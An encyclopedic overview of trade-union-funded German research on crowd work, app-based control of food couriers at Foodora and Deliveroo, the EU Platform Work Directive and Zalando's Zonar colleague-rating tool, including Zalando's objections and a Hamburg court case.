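# Research funded by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung on algorithmic management and platform work

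## The foundation, its research funding and the crowd work studies

The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung in Düsseldorf is the research and scholarship foundation of the German trade union confederation, the Deutscher Gewerkschaftsbund (DGB). It dates from 1977 and is named after the DGB's first chairman. It mainly promotes co-determination, the legal right of works councils and employee board members to take part in certain company decisions. Employees of a German establishment elect a works council to represent them to the employer, and the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz) sets out the council's rights.

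Much of the foundation's funding also comes from co-determination. Employee representatives sit on the supervisory boards of larger German companies, and union rules require them to give up most of their board fees, largely to the foundation. Federal money covers most of the scholarships. The DGB's chair heads the foundation's board. The foundation therefore has a stake in the subjects of the research it funds, which shows most clearly in the choice of research questions.

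The foundation does some of the research in-house. The Wirtschafts- und Sozialwissenschaftliches Institut (WSI) employs economists and social scientists who follow wages, collective bargaining and inequality, and the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (HSI) works on labour and social law. The research-funding programme (Forschungsförderung) instead pays outside researchers, mostly at universities, for fixed-term projects. These researchers can propose their own topic or answer a themed call. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Forschungsverbund* (2019), a brochure on one such call, lists fifteen projects from an ideas competition in summer 2016, including one on food couriers and one by the organisation AlgorithmWatch on personnel software. The call required all the teams to ask how digitalisation could serve co-determination and "good work", but let them choose their methods.

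A funded project usually has an advisory board (Projektbeirat) of academics and people from unions and works councils. They comment on the design and interim findings, and report the results to their organisations. The foundation publishes the full studies in its own series and summarises many of them in about a page in its magazine, Böckler Impuls.

Algorithmic management is the use of software instead of a human supervisor to assign, monitor, rate or sanction work. Platform work is work offered, assigned and paid for through a website or app, whether it is done online or in person. Crowd work is platform work done entirely online, such as image labelling, design or software testing, so it excludes food delivery. People analytics is the analysis of employee data to support or automate personnel decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal.

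### The survey of crowd workers

The funded research began with crowd work. At the time, academics knew little about crowd workers beyond a few studies of single platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and had no systematic knowledge of those in Germany. For *Crowd Worker in Deutschland*, Leimeister, Durward and Zogaj (2016) first interviewed a small group of crowd workers on two large platforms, then ran an online questionnaire from May to August 2015. They posted it as an ordinary job on four kinds of platform: microtask sites with very small jobs, marketplaces for freelance projects, design contests and software testing. They paid respondents between 3 and 18 euros for about half an hour's work.

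Leimeister and colleagues received 883 questionnaires and kept 434 after checking them for completeness, suspicious answer patterns and a link to Germany. This is the sample size usually cited for the study, but 186 of the 434 respondents were students on one platform, Mylittlejob, who had signed up within a few days. Because students do crowd work as a side job almost by definition, the researchers excluded them from the findings on education, pay, hours and insurance. Those findings are based on 248 people or fewer, more than half of them on marketplaces.

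| Platform type | Mean monthly income | Median monthly income | Mean weekly hours | Side earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microtask | €144 | €87 | 7.4 | 94% |
| Marketplace | €663 | €300 | 17.0 | 72% |
| Design | €662 | €400 | 14.0 | 81% |
| Testing | €411 | €50 | 8.1 | 86% |
| All | €543 | €200 | 13.7 | 79% |

Income here means earnings after platform fees but before tax and social contributions. Means and medians differ because a few people earned up to 10,000 euros a month, while 30 percent earned less than 100. Dividing mean income by mean hours gives roughly 9 euros an hour overall and about 4.50 on microtask sites. The statutory minimum wage in 2015 was 8.50 euros, but it did not cover the self-employed. The calculation is crude and the data are skewed, so these hourly figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

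The share of side earners is based on 217 answers, since the team also excluded respondents who said that money mattered little to them. Of these 217 people, 46 lived mainly from crowd work and earned about 1,500 euros a month on average. Two of the four platform types had five such people each, and a third had two.

The study found that 48 percent of the crowd workers held a university or college degree. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the question allowed several answers and someone with both a bachelor's and a master's degree could be counted twice. Three quarters had a school certificate that qualifies for higher education, a figure that double counting does not affect. These results contradict the picture of crowd workers as unskilled labour.

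Half of the respondents worked at varying times of day, and 83 percent worked mainly from home, which fits the promise of autonomy. According to the study's summary, most would take a permanent job with similar tasks if they could. However, the figures across the platform types come to about half, with marketplace workers leaning against it. Time pressure and workload, which all 434 respondents rated, scored below the midpoint of a five-point scale on every type of platform. Mental effort scored well above the midpoint.

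Some platforms monitored workers by taking screenshots at irregular intervals or recording the whole screen, usually to check the hours billed. A minority of respondents called this unfair or even immoral, and one complaint was that a single screenshot of a private email could make a diligent worker look lazy. Leimeister and colleagues report that the majority found the controls transparent, fair and useful, because they ensured payment for logged hours and excluded careless competitors. However, the question was open-ended, and the study gives no count for that majority. Some respondents also avoided hourly jobs so that they would not have to switch the monitoring on, so people who accept such jobs probably mind it less. Other respondents did not know the full range of methods the platforms used.

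Ratings may have constrained workers more than screenshots did. Clients scored workers, and the scores determined who got the well-paid jobs, while workers had few ways to score clients. Workers also couldn't take a good reputation to another site, so those who left had to start again with small, low-paid jobs.

### A say on the platform, and the market for training data

Gegenhuber, Ellmer and Scheba (2018), in *Partizipation von CrowdworkerInnen auf Crowdsourcing-Plattformen*, examined whether workers on six platforms can influence the rules that platforms set. They classified participation by mode (being informed, reporting problems, discussing or voting) and by subject (the single task, the organisation of work or company strategy). They found some participation but room for more, collected examples of good practice and proposed new instruments. Unlike co-determination through a works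 council, which has rights it can enforce against an employer, a forum or a vote on a platform lasts only as long as the operator wants it to. Most crowd workers are formally self-employed and have no works council.

Competition across borders weakens their position further, and evidence for this comes from the car industry. Self-driving cars depend on learning algorithms, which need vast numbers of examples labelled by hand. Schmidt's *Crowdsourced production of AI Training Data*, the English version of a 2019 study, describes how carmakers' demand for such data, strong since 2017, changed the crowdsourcing business. According to a press release from the science news service idw, he interviewed the heads of the new specialist platforms and some of their workers, and analysed publicly visible data on supply and demand. The managers' view is probably better represented than the workers'.

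The labelling became harder as the cars' systems improved. An anonymous crowd could no longer do it without preparation, so specialised platforms began to train their workers. According to the foundation's project summary, conditions partly improved, but pay fell further. Europeans and Americans found work only in niches or as hobbyists who accepted very little pay.

Much of the work went to Venezuela, then in deep economic crisis. Venezuela's share of visitors to one platform, Hive, rose from 55 percent in May 2018 to 76 percent that December. On Spare5 it had already reached 76 percent early in the year. A third platform, Remotask, drew more visitors from the Philippines (31 percent) than from Venezuela (15 percent). These figures show where people were looking for work, not how many workers each country had, how many tasks they finished or what they earned. Böckler Impuls (2019) describes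 the Venezuelans as digital migrant workers who moved between platforms like harvest hands and had come to depend on the jobs for foreign currency. Pay that undercut a German worker could be attractive in Caracas, which makes it hard to say what a fair rate would be or which union should negotiate it.

### How many people, and why it might not matter

None of these studies could show how many people in Germany did such work. Two surveys that the Federal Labour Ministry published gave estimates that differed by a factor of five. The 2018 *Crowdworking Monitor* estimated that 4.8 percent of the voting-age population were active crowd workers. A 2017 survey found that 0.3 percent did paid tasks online and another 0.6 percent did platform work on location, under 1 percent in total.

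Definitions do not explain the gap, since the *Monitor* also counted both online and on-the-spot tasks. Lücking, in *Arbeiten in der Plattformökonomie*, an overview that the research-funding programme published in October 2019, points to error correction, because the 2017 survey excluded answers from people who had plainly misjudged their own activity. When platform work is rare, even a few such mistakes can greatly inflate the result. If 1 percent of people really do platform work and 4 in every 100 of the others wrongly say that they do, the survey result is about 5 percent. The *Monitor* was also an online survey of internet users, weighted to match the electorate, whereas the 2017 survey was a telephone survey of 10,000 people. People who answer online polls may also be more likely to take online jobs, and weighting by age or sex cannot fully correct for that. The lower figure looks more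 reliable, though it too is an estimate from 2017 and is a poor guide to platform work today.

Lücking accepted that platform work in Europe was marginal, but argued that platforms were a testing ground for ways of controlling work that were spreading to other parts of the economy. Badly paid, insecure self-employment existed before platforms, but they had standardised contracts and processes so far that hiring someone for a five-minute job took a few clicks. Their power came from the data this produced and the algorithms that evaluated it, not from owning expensive machines. Software could then replace a supervisor while appearing neutral and technical to the people it directed. The same methods could be used on employees, and crowdsourcing firms were already selling their systems to companies for use with their own staff.

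More recent evidence supports the first half of that argument better than the second. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, and the European Labour Authority (ELA) surveyed online platform workers in 15 member states and received almost 4,000 responses. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that 78 percent of respondents said a platform tracked their time, 67 percent that it monitored their communications and 53 percent that it captured their screens or keystrokes. Around two thirds saw themselves on leaderboards. Roughly a fifth to a quarter worked on platforms that immediately suspend or remove people for substandard work.

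Eurofound groups these practices into four patterns. The strictest combines close surveillance, competitive rankings, little choice of tasks and sanctions, and covers 43 percent of respondents. Almost a third face rankings and restricted choice of tasks with moderate monitoring. Another 14 percent choose their own tasks but are closely monitored, and the last 14 percent are largely left alone. More than half of the software developers fall under the strictest pattern, which is evidence against the old assumption that this kind of control suits only simple, repetitive jobs.

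The survey gives no head count of platform workers and no separate German figure, so it does not settle the earlier dispute about numbers. Its shares also do not match those in the 2016 study, which covered a different group and used different questions. Like Lücking, Eurofound calls online platform work a test case for ordinary employment. But a survey of platform workers can only show how platforms manage people. Finding out whether employers copy them requires research inside companies, such as the later project on colleague ratings at the fashion retailer Zalando.

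### What the unions took from it

Unions helped shape the 2016 survey, though its influence on them is harder to document. Leimeister and colleagues took questions from the DGB's index of job quality and added others after feedback from the project's advisory board. They also asked crowd workers whether union representation would make sense for them. Only 51 percent of the 248 respondents said yes. Support ranged from 40 percent among testers to 69 percent among designers, who often go unpaid for contest entries.

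The findings then reached union readers through the Böckler Impuls article *Die digitalen Tagelöhner* (2016), which cited 434 respondents without mentioning that the figures on pay and education came from a smaller group. It also reversed one result, saying that just over half of those living mainly from crowd work made no provision for old age, when in the study 53 percent of them did. The difference is a handful of people, but most works councils will have seen the magazine's version.

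To address weak social protection, Lücking also took up the economist Enzo Weber's idea of "digital social security". A platform would pay a fixed percentage of every fee into a personal account for the worker, and an international body would transfer the money to the worker's national insurance system. This would spare both sides the paperwork of insuring thousands of tiny jobs. Nobody had yet decided which kinds of insurance it should cover, or what to do about platforms that move to countries where the payments can't be enforced.

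In 2015 IG Metall, the metalworkers' union and the largest union in the DGB, opened a website called Fair Crowd Work that assessed platforms from the workers' point of view. It began admitting self-employed members in 2016. Testbirds, a testing platform in Munich, had started a voluntary code of conduct in 2015 that included fair pay among its principles, and eight platforms had signed it by 2017. In November 2017 IG Metall and the signatories set up an ombuds office where crowd workers could take disputes.

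The website and the first version of the code both came before the survey appeared in July 2016, so they cannot have resulted from it. The ombuds office came afterward and dealt with complaints like those respondents had raised, such as clients rejecting work and not paying for it. The timing and shared subject make a link plausible, but they are not evidence that the union acted on the survey, and IG Metall had been dealing with platforms directly for two years by then.

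## App control of food couriers at Foodora and Deliveroo

Foodora and Deliveroo delivered restaurant meals by bicycle in German cities in the late 2010s. Their couriers did almost the same work with almost the same kind of app, but Foodora employed its couriers, while Deliveroo hired them as self-employed contractors. This gave researchers an unusually clean comparison of what the software did under each type of contract.

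Ivanova, Bronowicka and colleagues (2018), in *Foodora and Deliveroo*, compared how the two firms' apps controlled couriers in Berlin, as part of the research-funding programme. The team of two sociologists and two legal scholars interviewed couriers at both firms, supervisors and union representatives, observed the work, and went to couriers' meetings and demonstrations. They also read the firms' emails, newsletters and job descriptions. These methods are good for finding out how the control worked, but they can't show how many couriers lost shifts or money because of it.

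### One delivery, step by step

The app split each delivery into five steps: accepting the order, riding to the restaurant, collecting the food, riding to the customer and handing the food over. The courier had to confirm every step with a tap. According to Böckler Impuls' *Die App hat alle im Griff* (2018), a summary of the study, the customer's address appeared only after the courier had picked up the food. Couriers therefore accepted orders without knowing how long they would take.

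Schreyer and Schrape found the same sequence at Foodora in *Plattformökonomie und Erwerbsarbeit* (2018), another working paper from the programme. One courier told them, in a passage Lücking quotes, "You only ever get the bare minimum of information and work step by step."

The platform received much more information from couriers than it gave them. It followed each courier by GPS and logged their taps in the app in real time. If the software registered something unusual, such as a courier who had stopped moving or waited too long, it sent an automatic message. A human supervisor stepped in only if the messages had no effect, which rarely happened. Many couriers told the researchers that they minded instructions from an algorithm less than those from a human boss. That may be an advantage of the system, but it may also mean that couriers notice this kind of control less. The researchers lean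 towards the second interpretation and think it helps explain why couriers felt autonomous.

Deliveroo could have shown the address earlier. It later ran a trial in Berlin that showed couriers the drop-off point and their total earnings in advance. In return, Deliveroo replaced the flat fee of 5 euros with one that varied with distance.

### How the ranking limited the choice of shifts

Both firms described their couriers as micro-entrepreneurs who shaped their own work. This was partly true, since couriers chose their shifts and the part of the city they worked in, and neither firm prescribed a route or a speed. This made planning difficult for managers, who needed enough couriers on the road at busy times without ordering anyone to be there.

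They solved it by ranking the couriers. The software turned the tracking data into statistics on each courier's performance, and *The App as a Boss?* (2018), a second version of the study, reports that it sorted couriers into three categories. Every week the top group picked its shifts first and the bottom group picked last. If a Friday evening had 20 places and 25 couriers in the top group wanted one, no places would be left for the other two groups. Lücking describes a slightly stricter version, in which only the "best performers" could see the most lucrative shifts.

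WageIndicator's *When the boss is an app* (2019) sums up the conclusion in English: couriers got the promised autonomy only if they met the companies' performance standards. Couriers in the top group could arrange work around a degree course, but they had to keep meeting the standards to retain that freedom. Couriers did not know exactly how the software calculated their position.

Deliveroo added to the pressure by paying per delivery, which gave couriers a reason to ride fast and book the busiest shifts. Foodora used bonuses for the same purpose. The apps also showed couriers detailed statistics and compared them with the average. Schreyer and Schrape found that Foodora's "Rider Captain Challenge" compared all the firm's locations and ranked the best cities. Couriers compared their own figures on social networks.

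Lücking notes that the algorithms in use were much simpler than theories of algorithmic management would suggest, and that to control couriers it was enough that they believed the system was complex and intelligent. If that is right, secrecy helped the companies control couriers, because a courier who doesn't know whether a ten-minute break counts against them will probably take fewer breaks.

### Similar control under two contracts

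| | Foodora | Deliveroo |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Employee, on a temporary contract | Self-employed |
| Pay | €9 an hour, plus bonuses | €5 per delivery |
| Refusing or cancelling orders | Not allowed | Allowed at any time |
| Choice of shifts | Weekly, best-ranked couriers first | Weekly, best-ranked couriers first |
| Tracking | GPS and taps, in real time | GPS and taps, in real time |
| Bicycle and phone | Courier's own | Courier's own |

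A self-employed Deliveroo courier had to make 1.8 deliveries an hour to match Foodora's hourly wage, and more than that to cover the cost of their own insurance. In a slow hour, a Foodora courier still earned 9 euros, while a Deliveroo courier might earn nothing.

The contract also decides which law applies, since only employees have a right to the minimum wage, sick pay, holidays and a works council. Under German law, an employee is roughly someone who works under another's instructions and in personal dependence, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. The right to refuse orders was therefore important to Deliveroo. Lücking, drawing on the Berlin study, writes that the firm designed its rules to avoid any suspicion that its couriers were employees.

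The researchers doubted that this was enough. One of their arguments was that an entrepreneur weighs up a job before taking it, which someone who can't see the destination can hardly do. This is their weaker argument, because a taxi driver waiting at a rank often doesn't know the destination either, and some taxi drivers are plainly self-employed.

Ivanova and colleagues also suggest that being integrated into the app amounts to being integrated into a work organisation, which in their view should count alongside instructions in deciding who is an employee. Deliveroo ran nearly the same business as Foodora, an ordinary employer, through nearly the same app, so it is hard to see why only Foodora should count as having a workforce.

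Still, the right to refuse orders was a real difference, and Foodora's couriers did not have it. Its value depended on whether couriers could refuse orders without falling in the ranking, and they did not know how the ranking worked. Lücking also thought it unlikely that everyone who works through a platform would count as an employee, and noted that many don't want to. Because a new legal definition would leave some couriers out, Lücking also called for better social protection for the self-employed.

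### Couriers in other cities

Heiner Heiland, a sociologist, spent years studying the same two firms across Germany, which helps show whether the Berlin findings apply elsewhere. The University of Göttingen's *Research Projects* lists the foundation's funding for this work on couriers' "interest politics" from April 2016 to January 2022. Heiland began it as a doctoral student on one of the foundation's scholarships.

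For *Controlling space, controlling labour?* (2021), Heiland interviewed 35 couriers in seven cities between February and October 2018, 21 from Foodora and 14 from Deliveroo, for an average of 80 minutes each. Heiland also spent more than 500 hours in the field in five cities, partly accompanying couriers and partly working as one, for Foodora in two cities and for Deliveroo in four. This fieldwork allowed Heiland to test how the app reacted to particular actions, which isn't possible in an interview. Nearly half of the 35 interviewees had management experience, were senior riders or sat on a works council. They could explain the system unusually well, but the sample is less informative about how newcomers experienced it.

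Heiland found the same basic arrangement as the Berlin team and also examined its geography. The platforms used location data and geofencing (virtual boundaries on a map) to set corridors within which couriers could move as they liked. Couriers sometimes got around these limits. They rarely met on the street, so they exchanged information in chat groups they ran themselves. Heiland also cites an earlier survey in which 90 percent of the German couriers sampled felt at the mercy of the technology.

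At the time, Foodora operated in 34 German cities and Deliveroo in 15. Neither published its number of couriers, but Heiland estimated the total at 2,500 to 5,000. A separate survey by Heiland, which Lücking summarises, found that couriers were 29 years old on average and worked an average of 72 hours a month. Just over half had a school certificate that qualified them for university, and 23 percent had a degree. Most saw the job as a temporary sideline and had started within the previous six months. This turnover matters for the unions because couriers who plan to leave soon have little reason to stand for a works council.

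### What carries over to today's platforms

By October 2019, Lieferando had taken over Foodora and Deliveroo had left Germany, so the research describes two apps that couriers in Germany no longer use.

*Algorithmisches Management bei App-basierten Lieferdiensten*, published in IAB-Forum, reports on a survey of gig workers at app-based delivery services by the Institut für Arbeitsmarkt- und Berufsforschung (IAB), the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. Almost half of those subject to algorithmic management feel monitored by it. This is consistent with the earlier research. Tracking clearly outlasted the two firms, and the Berlin couriers had already shown that people can work under constant tracking without minding it much. The share is far below Heiland's 90 percent, but his figure is for couriers who felt at the mercy of technology, which is different from feeling watched.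 Neither figure shows whether today's platforms still assign shifts by rank, so the 2018 findings on the three groups still describe only Foodora and Deliveroo.

Contracts have changed more than tracking since 2018, when the dispute was about whether couriers worked for the platform as employees or contractors. Since then, subcontractors have come between platforms and couriers. The Berlin broadcaster rbb investigated the subcontractors of Uber Eats, Lieferando and Wolt and found pay far below the minimum wage, missing employment rights and front men who concealed who was responsible. The platforms replied that their contracts require subcontractors to obey the law and that they punish violations, if necessary by ending the cooperation.

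Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, reported that conditions on German platforms had deteriorated over three years. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Keine fairen Arbeitsbedingungen bei Bolt, Wolt, Uber und Lieferando* that a year later Lieferando had become worse again, while Wolt and Uber Eats were as poor as before.

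### What the unions demand, and where the demands came from

The Gewerkschaft Nahrung-Genuss-Gaststätten (NGG), the DGB's union for food and catering workers, organises couriers. The NGG and the DGB want platforms to employ couriers directly, accept works councils and disclose their algorithms, and they want the law to presume employment in cases of doubt. Only some of these demands come from the funded studies.

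The push for works councils came largely from the couriers. For *Interessenvertretung bei Crowd- und Gigwork*, Haipeter and Hoose (2019) interviewed people who ran three initiatives to represent platform workers, one of which aimed to found works councils at delivery services. They concluded that local work favours organising from below because couriers in the same city can meet. Deliveroo couriers in Cologne had started the campaign Liefern am Limit ("delivering at the limit") in 2018, and it later joined NGG. Foodora accepted works councils in some cities, though reluctantly, according to Heiland. Temporary contracts made these councils fragile, since members lose their seats when their contracts run out.

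The demand for a broader definition of "employee" predates the courier research. Haipeter and Hoose describe it as a union demand and trace it to a 2017 publication. That same year, the foundation's expert commission on the future of work recommended redefining the term. The Berlin study later supplied a good example for the unions' argument.

Lücking's demand for disclosure has the clearest link to the funded work. Drawing on the withheld address and the unexplained ranking described in the two 2018 papers, Lücking demanded that couriers see the full extent of an order before accepting it. Real co-determination would go further and let couriers help decide the rules the algorithms follow. Lücking suggested that the same data could also serve the couriers, for example by assigning orders to avoid unnecessary rides between deliveries.

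The proposal to require direct employment of couriers is modelled on the meat industry, where Germany banned subcontracted labour in slaughtering and meat cutting after years of scandals. It cannot have come from the 2018 studies, which were not about subcontracting. Sell (2026), in *Die Essenslieferdienste waren auf der Tagesordnung im Bundesrat*, traces how the idea reached food delivery. In November 2025 a majority of the labour and social affairs ministers of the German states called for the same rule for couriers. Schirrmeister (2026), in *Festanstellung für Kuriere*, reports a further push from the Saarland in July 2026. In September the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, asked the federal government to ban subcontractors in platform-based delivery.

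The main legal objection is that such a ban interferes with companies' freedom to organise their business. In January 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint against the meat industry rule. The legal scholars Anneliese Kärcher and Manfred Walser then argued in the foundation's journal WSI-Mitteilungen that a similar rule would be lawful for parcel delivery, where they see comparable conditions. Sell also quotes a critic, the Bonn law professor Stefan Greiner, who considers the ruling narrow and fears that politicians will treat it as an invitation to regulate other industries. Greiner has a point about scope, because the court accepted a ban for slaughterhouses with a long record of abuse. Supporters of a ban for food delivery would have to show that the industry's record is comparable, and the rbb findings on subcontractors would help them more than the 2018 studies would.

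### The EU directive and the missing German law

The EU addressed employment status in the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which the member states adopted in October 2024. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) recounts that no state voted against it and only Germany abstained, because its coalition was divided.

The directive centres on a rebuttable presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to prove otherwise. In 2018, a Deliveroo courier would have had to go to court and prove employment without knowing how the app worked. Under the directive, the courier would point to the app's tracking and ranking, and Deliveroo would have to explain why they did not amount to control. Each country defines direction and control in its own law, so much of the presumption's effect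 depends on that definition.

The directive also requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data these systems use, and which main parameters count and how heavily. This explicitly includes decisions about access to work assignments, so a platform would have to explain a ranking like the one in Berlin. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while they are not working. A human has to make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the platform has to answer a request for review within two weeks.

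Most of these rules apply to the self-employed as well as to employees. This fits the finding that Foodora and Deliveroo controlled their couriers in much the same way under different contracts. But the rule against systems that put undue pressure on workers protects only employees. The directive does not expressly require platforms to show couriers the customer's address before they accept an order, so Lücking's first demand would remain open.

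Subcontracting is harder to deal with because a presumption of employment does little for a courier who already has an employment contract with a subcontractor that pays too little and may disappear. The directive requires countries to give people who work through intermediaries the same level of protection as those who contract directly with a platform, but it does not ban intermediaries.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and Germany missed the deadline. On 26 November, rbb's *Deutschland verfehlt EU-Frist für besseren Schutz von Lieferfahrern* quoted the Federal Labour Ministry as saying that not even a ministerial draft existed. The ministry promised one soon but gave no timetable. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia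 and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws. Until Germany passes such a law, couriers generally can't rely on the directive directly against a platform, because directives bind states and not private companies.

Unions and platforms have no draft German law to debate yet, and the public dispute has centred on direct employment. In December 2025, Bärbel Bas, then labour minister, announced that the ministry would examine whether to require it. That requirement could become part of the same law and is now delayed with it. The Lieferando Workers Collective, a self-organised group of couriers, told rbb that they felt abandoned by the government. It warned that no legal courier jobs would be left without direct employment and consistent application of the directive. The European Commission would not comment on the expected delay, but it can open infringement proceedings against Germany.

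In *Employees without Employers* (2026), Bronowicka and Kocher, two members of the 2018 team, support a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery. They had earlier questioned whether Deliveroo's couriers were really self-employed. Many couriers are now employees on paper, but it is difficult to identify their employer.

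## Colleague ratings at Zalando

Zalando, an online fashion retailer that started in Berlin in 2008, used a tool called Zonar to sort its office staff into low, good and top performers, largely on the basis of ratings they gave each other. The company presented Zonar to staff in early 2016, ran a pilot, and began using it for decisions on pay and promotion in March 2017. Because these staff were employees of an ordinary company, the case tests Lücking's claim that platforms' ways of controlling work were spreading to the rest of the economy.

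With the foundation's funding, Staab and Geschke of Berlin's Humboldt University studied how Zonar worked in the Berlin offices. *Ratings als arbeitspolitisches Konfliktfeld* (2020) is a slightly revised version of their study, first published in autumn 2019. They analysed presentations and training material and consulted experts on labour and data protection law. They also interviewed ten employees for about an hour each and held two group discussions, with five and eight employees. Eight of the ten interviewees had been through the whole rating process more than once. Zalando's management did not give interviews, so the study is much stronger on how staff experienced Zonar than on its code or the reasons for introducing it.

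*Digitale Beschäftigtenratings in der tertiären Arbeitswelt* (Staab and Geschke 2020), an article based on the same research, calls the tool RADAR and does not name the company. It includes some details that the study lacks.

### From nomination to pay

At the start of a rating round, each employee proposed at least ten colleagues they had worked with closely. Their supervisor chose five of them and could also add others. The chosen colleagues then wrote a "provider statement", which combined points on a scale with written comments and examples. Interviewees said that each statement took them one to three hours.

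Only the supervisor saw the full statements. The supervisor decided which parts to use, added an assessment and wrote a summary for a People Review Committee of specialists in related occupations. The committee also received the ratings and data from the personnel database. It concentrated on people whose points put them in the top or bottom group and on cases where the supervisor and colleagues disagreed. One interviewee had heard that it spent about six minutes on each person.

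The committee rated employees as low, good or top performers and decided who was ready for promotion, which was mainly open to top performers. One employee had been doing a higher-level job for half a year but stayed on the old salary because the committee had not approved the promotion. Top performers qualified for real pay rises. The good performers whose pay Staab and Geschke looked at got rises that roughly covered inflation. According to the interviewees, low performers usually got nothing, and those on temporary contracts had to fear for their jobs.

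Staff could also rate each other at any time of year, which took 3 to 15 minutes. Zalando tried out a phone app for this but later suspended it.

### The cap on ratings of weaknesses

In the first version, colleagues could rate only strengths, on a scale of one to five. Version 2.0 had a six-point scale and rating rounds every six months instead of every year. It also required as many weaknesses ("development areas") as strengths, so someone who rated a colleague on six topics had to name three weaknesses.

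Raters had to score the strengths first, and the software did not let them give any of these weaknesses more points than the lowest-rated strength. One interviewee said that it showed an error message if a rater tried.

This example uses invented numbers. It assumes the score was a simple average, because the formula was not public and staff did not know whether Zalando weighted the ratings. A rater gives three strengths 5, 4 and 3 points, and would like to give the three weaknesses 4, 4 and 3.

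| | Strengths | Weaknesses | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rater wants | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 3.83 |
| What the software allows | 5, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.50 |

The lowest strength has 3 points, which caps the weaknesses at 3, so two of them lose a point each. A rater who knew the rule could have raised the cap to 4 by giving that strength 4 points.

The cap makes some sense on its own, since it is odd to rate a weakness above a strength. It makes less sense if raters have to name weaknesses they don't see, because a "weakness" may then just be something the person does slightly less well than everything else.

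The labels on the scale also favoured low ratings. The third of the six steps already meant "company standard", and staff knew the top one as "unicorn level". Staab and Geschke conclude that Zalando designed the tool to produce low scores and hold down wages. They also point out that management could make the three groups any size it liked. If so, it could save money without low scores, although low scores would have helped it justify small pay rises as the verdict of colleagues. Without evidence from management, Zalando's intent is a guess.

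### How staff experienced it

Interviewees described Zonar as "360-degree surveillance". One said they could no longer simply have a bad day, because a small incident might turn up in their feedback months later. Nobody knew who would rate whom until shortly before the round, which made this worse by giving staff a reason to collect examples about everyone they worked with.

Several interviewees compared the tool to the methods of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which got people to inform on each other. Thomasson, who covered the study for Reuters in November 2019, cited this history to explain why colleague feedback is a sensitive subject in Germany.

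Zonar also increased competition. Employees saw their results on a web-shaped chart, next to the averages for their department and, later, their pay grade. They competed for few places at the top, which interviewees put at 2 to 3 percent of staff in most departments. Some supervisors pushed for harsher ratings. When one top performer refused to write negative feedback about a colleague, the supervisor replied that the employee surely wanted to be a top performer again that year. The employee called this blackmail. Another employee regretted their negative comments, was not allowed to delete them, and resigned a week later.

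Many Berlin couriers minded an algorithm less than a human boss, but staff at Zalando complained that they no longer had a boss to argue with. Colleagues, a supervisor and a committee had all contributed to the final rating, so nobody seemed responsible for it.

Some employees also saw benefits. Praise from colleagues reinforced what had gone well in a project, and many supervisors got a better picture of their staff. Some people had welcomed Zonar at first because they hoped for a clearer path to promotion and higher pay. Several would have accepted a version that took more account of employees' interests.

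Staff found ways around the tool. They rated colleagues "always a tick better" than they deserved, and nominated people who thought well of them. One interviewee left out anyone who might have seen them make a mistake. Others gave feedback only when they had to. Staab and Geschke think that Zalando made naming weaknesses compulsory in response to these generous ratings. This is plausible, since a scale is of little use if everyone gets top marks, but the new rule also punished staff who had rated honestly.

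The tool also took a lot of time. Middle managers said they wrote ten or more statements per round, at one to three hours each, for a total of at least 10 to 30 hours. They had no time set aside for this and got no pay for the resulting overtime. The researchers doubt that Zonar made Zalando more efficient, but they had no productivity data to test this.

### Zalando's objections

Zalando replied the day before the study's release to the press. Its *Our Statement on the Hans Böckler Foundation Study* (2019) put the number of employees eligible for Zonar at 5,000 out of about 14,000. The study's ten interviews therefore covered 0.2 percent of eligible employees, and Zalando called the study unrepresentative. The company had declined to take part because it considered the project biased from the outset.

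The percentage is correct, although it leaves out the group discussions. Ten interviews are enough to show that the software had a cap or that a supervisor put pressure on someone, but not how many of the 5,000 felt stressed. Staab and Geschke call their work exploratory and say that only further research could show whether the findings apply to other companies. They say the lack of management interviews is perhaps the biggest problem, because they could not check their assumptions about how the software worked. Even so, they state some conclusions, such as the general damage to the working atmosphere, more firmly than this evidence allows.

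Zalando also cited a staff survey from September 2019, in which 67 percent said they would recommend the company as an employer and 13 percent said they wanted to leave within one to two years. These figures don't measure what staff think of Zonar, and people can like their employer but dislike how it rates them.

The company's point about pay is more serious. It said its average pay rises in 2018 and 2019 were well above the German average of 3.1 percent. Inflation was below 2 percent in both years. If 97 percent of a workforce got a rise of 2 percent, the other 3 percent would need a rise of almost 39 percent to bring the average to 3.1 percent. Zalando's average also covers the 9,000 people outside Zonar, so it does not disprove the study's account of office pay. But the claim that only 2 to 3 percent were top performers needs better evidence, and Staab and Geschke call their own evidence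 on the size of the groups inconsistent.

Zalando also accused the study of factual errors. For example, it called the statement that management had dissolved some works councils "nonsense" because an employer has no legal power to do so. The study's example came from an employee of a subsidiary with a works council. Zalando closed the subsidiary, citing losses, and according to the employee reopened it under another name half a year later. The employee suspected that the works council was the reason for the closure. Closing a company can end its works council without anyone formally dissolving it, so both sides may be describing the same event.

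### The court case in Hamburg

The other alleged error led to a court case, which Staab and Geschke recount in the foreword to the revised edition. In late November 2019, Zalando's lawyers demanded that the authors and the foundation stop making eight statements from the study. They refused, and Zalando asked the Hamburg Regional Court for an injunction against two of the eight, both about co-determination.

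Zalando withdrew its request on the first statement after the court commented on it. The second statement was that the authors had found no sign of works council involvement in Zonar. On 3 January 2020, the court rejected Zalando's request to ban this statement. Zalando appealed, and on 9 March the Hamburg Higher Regional Court banned it.

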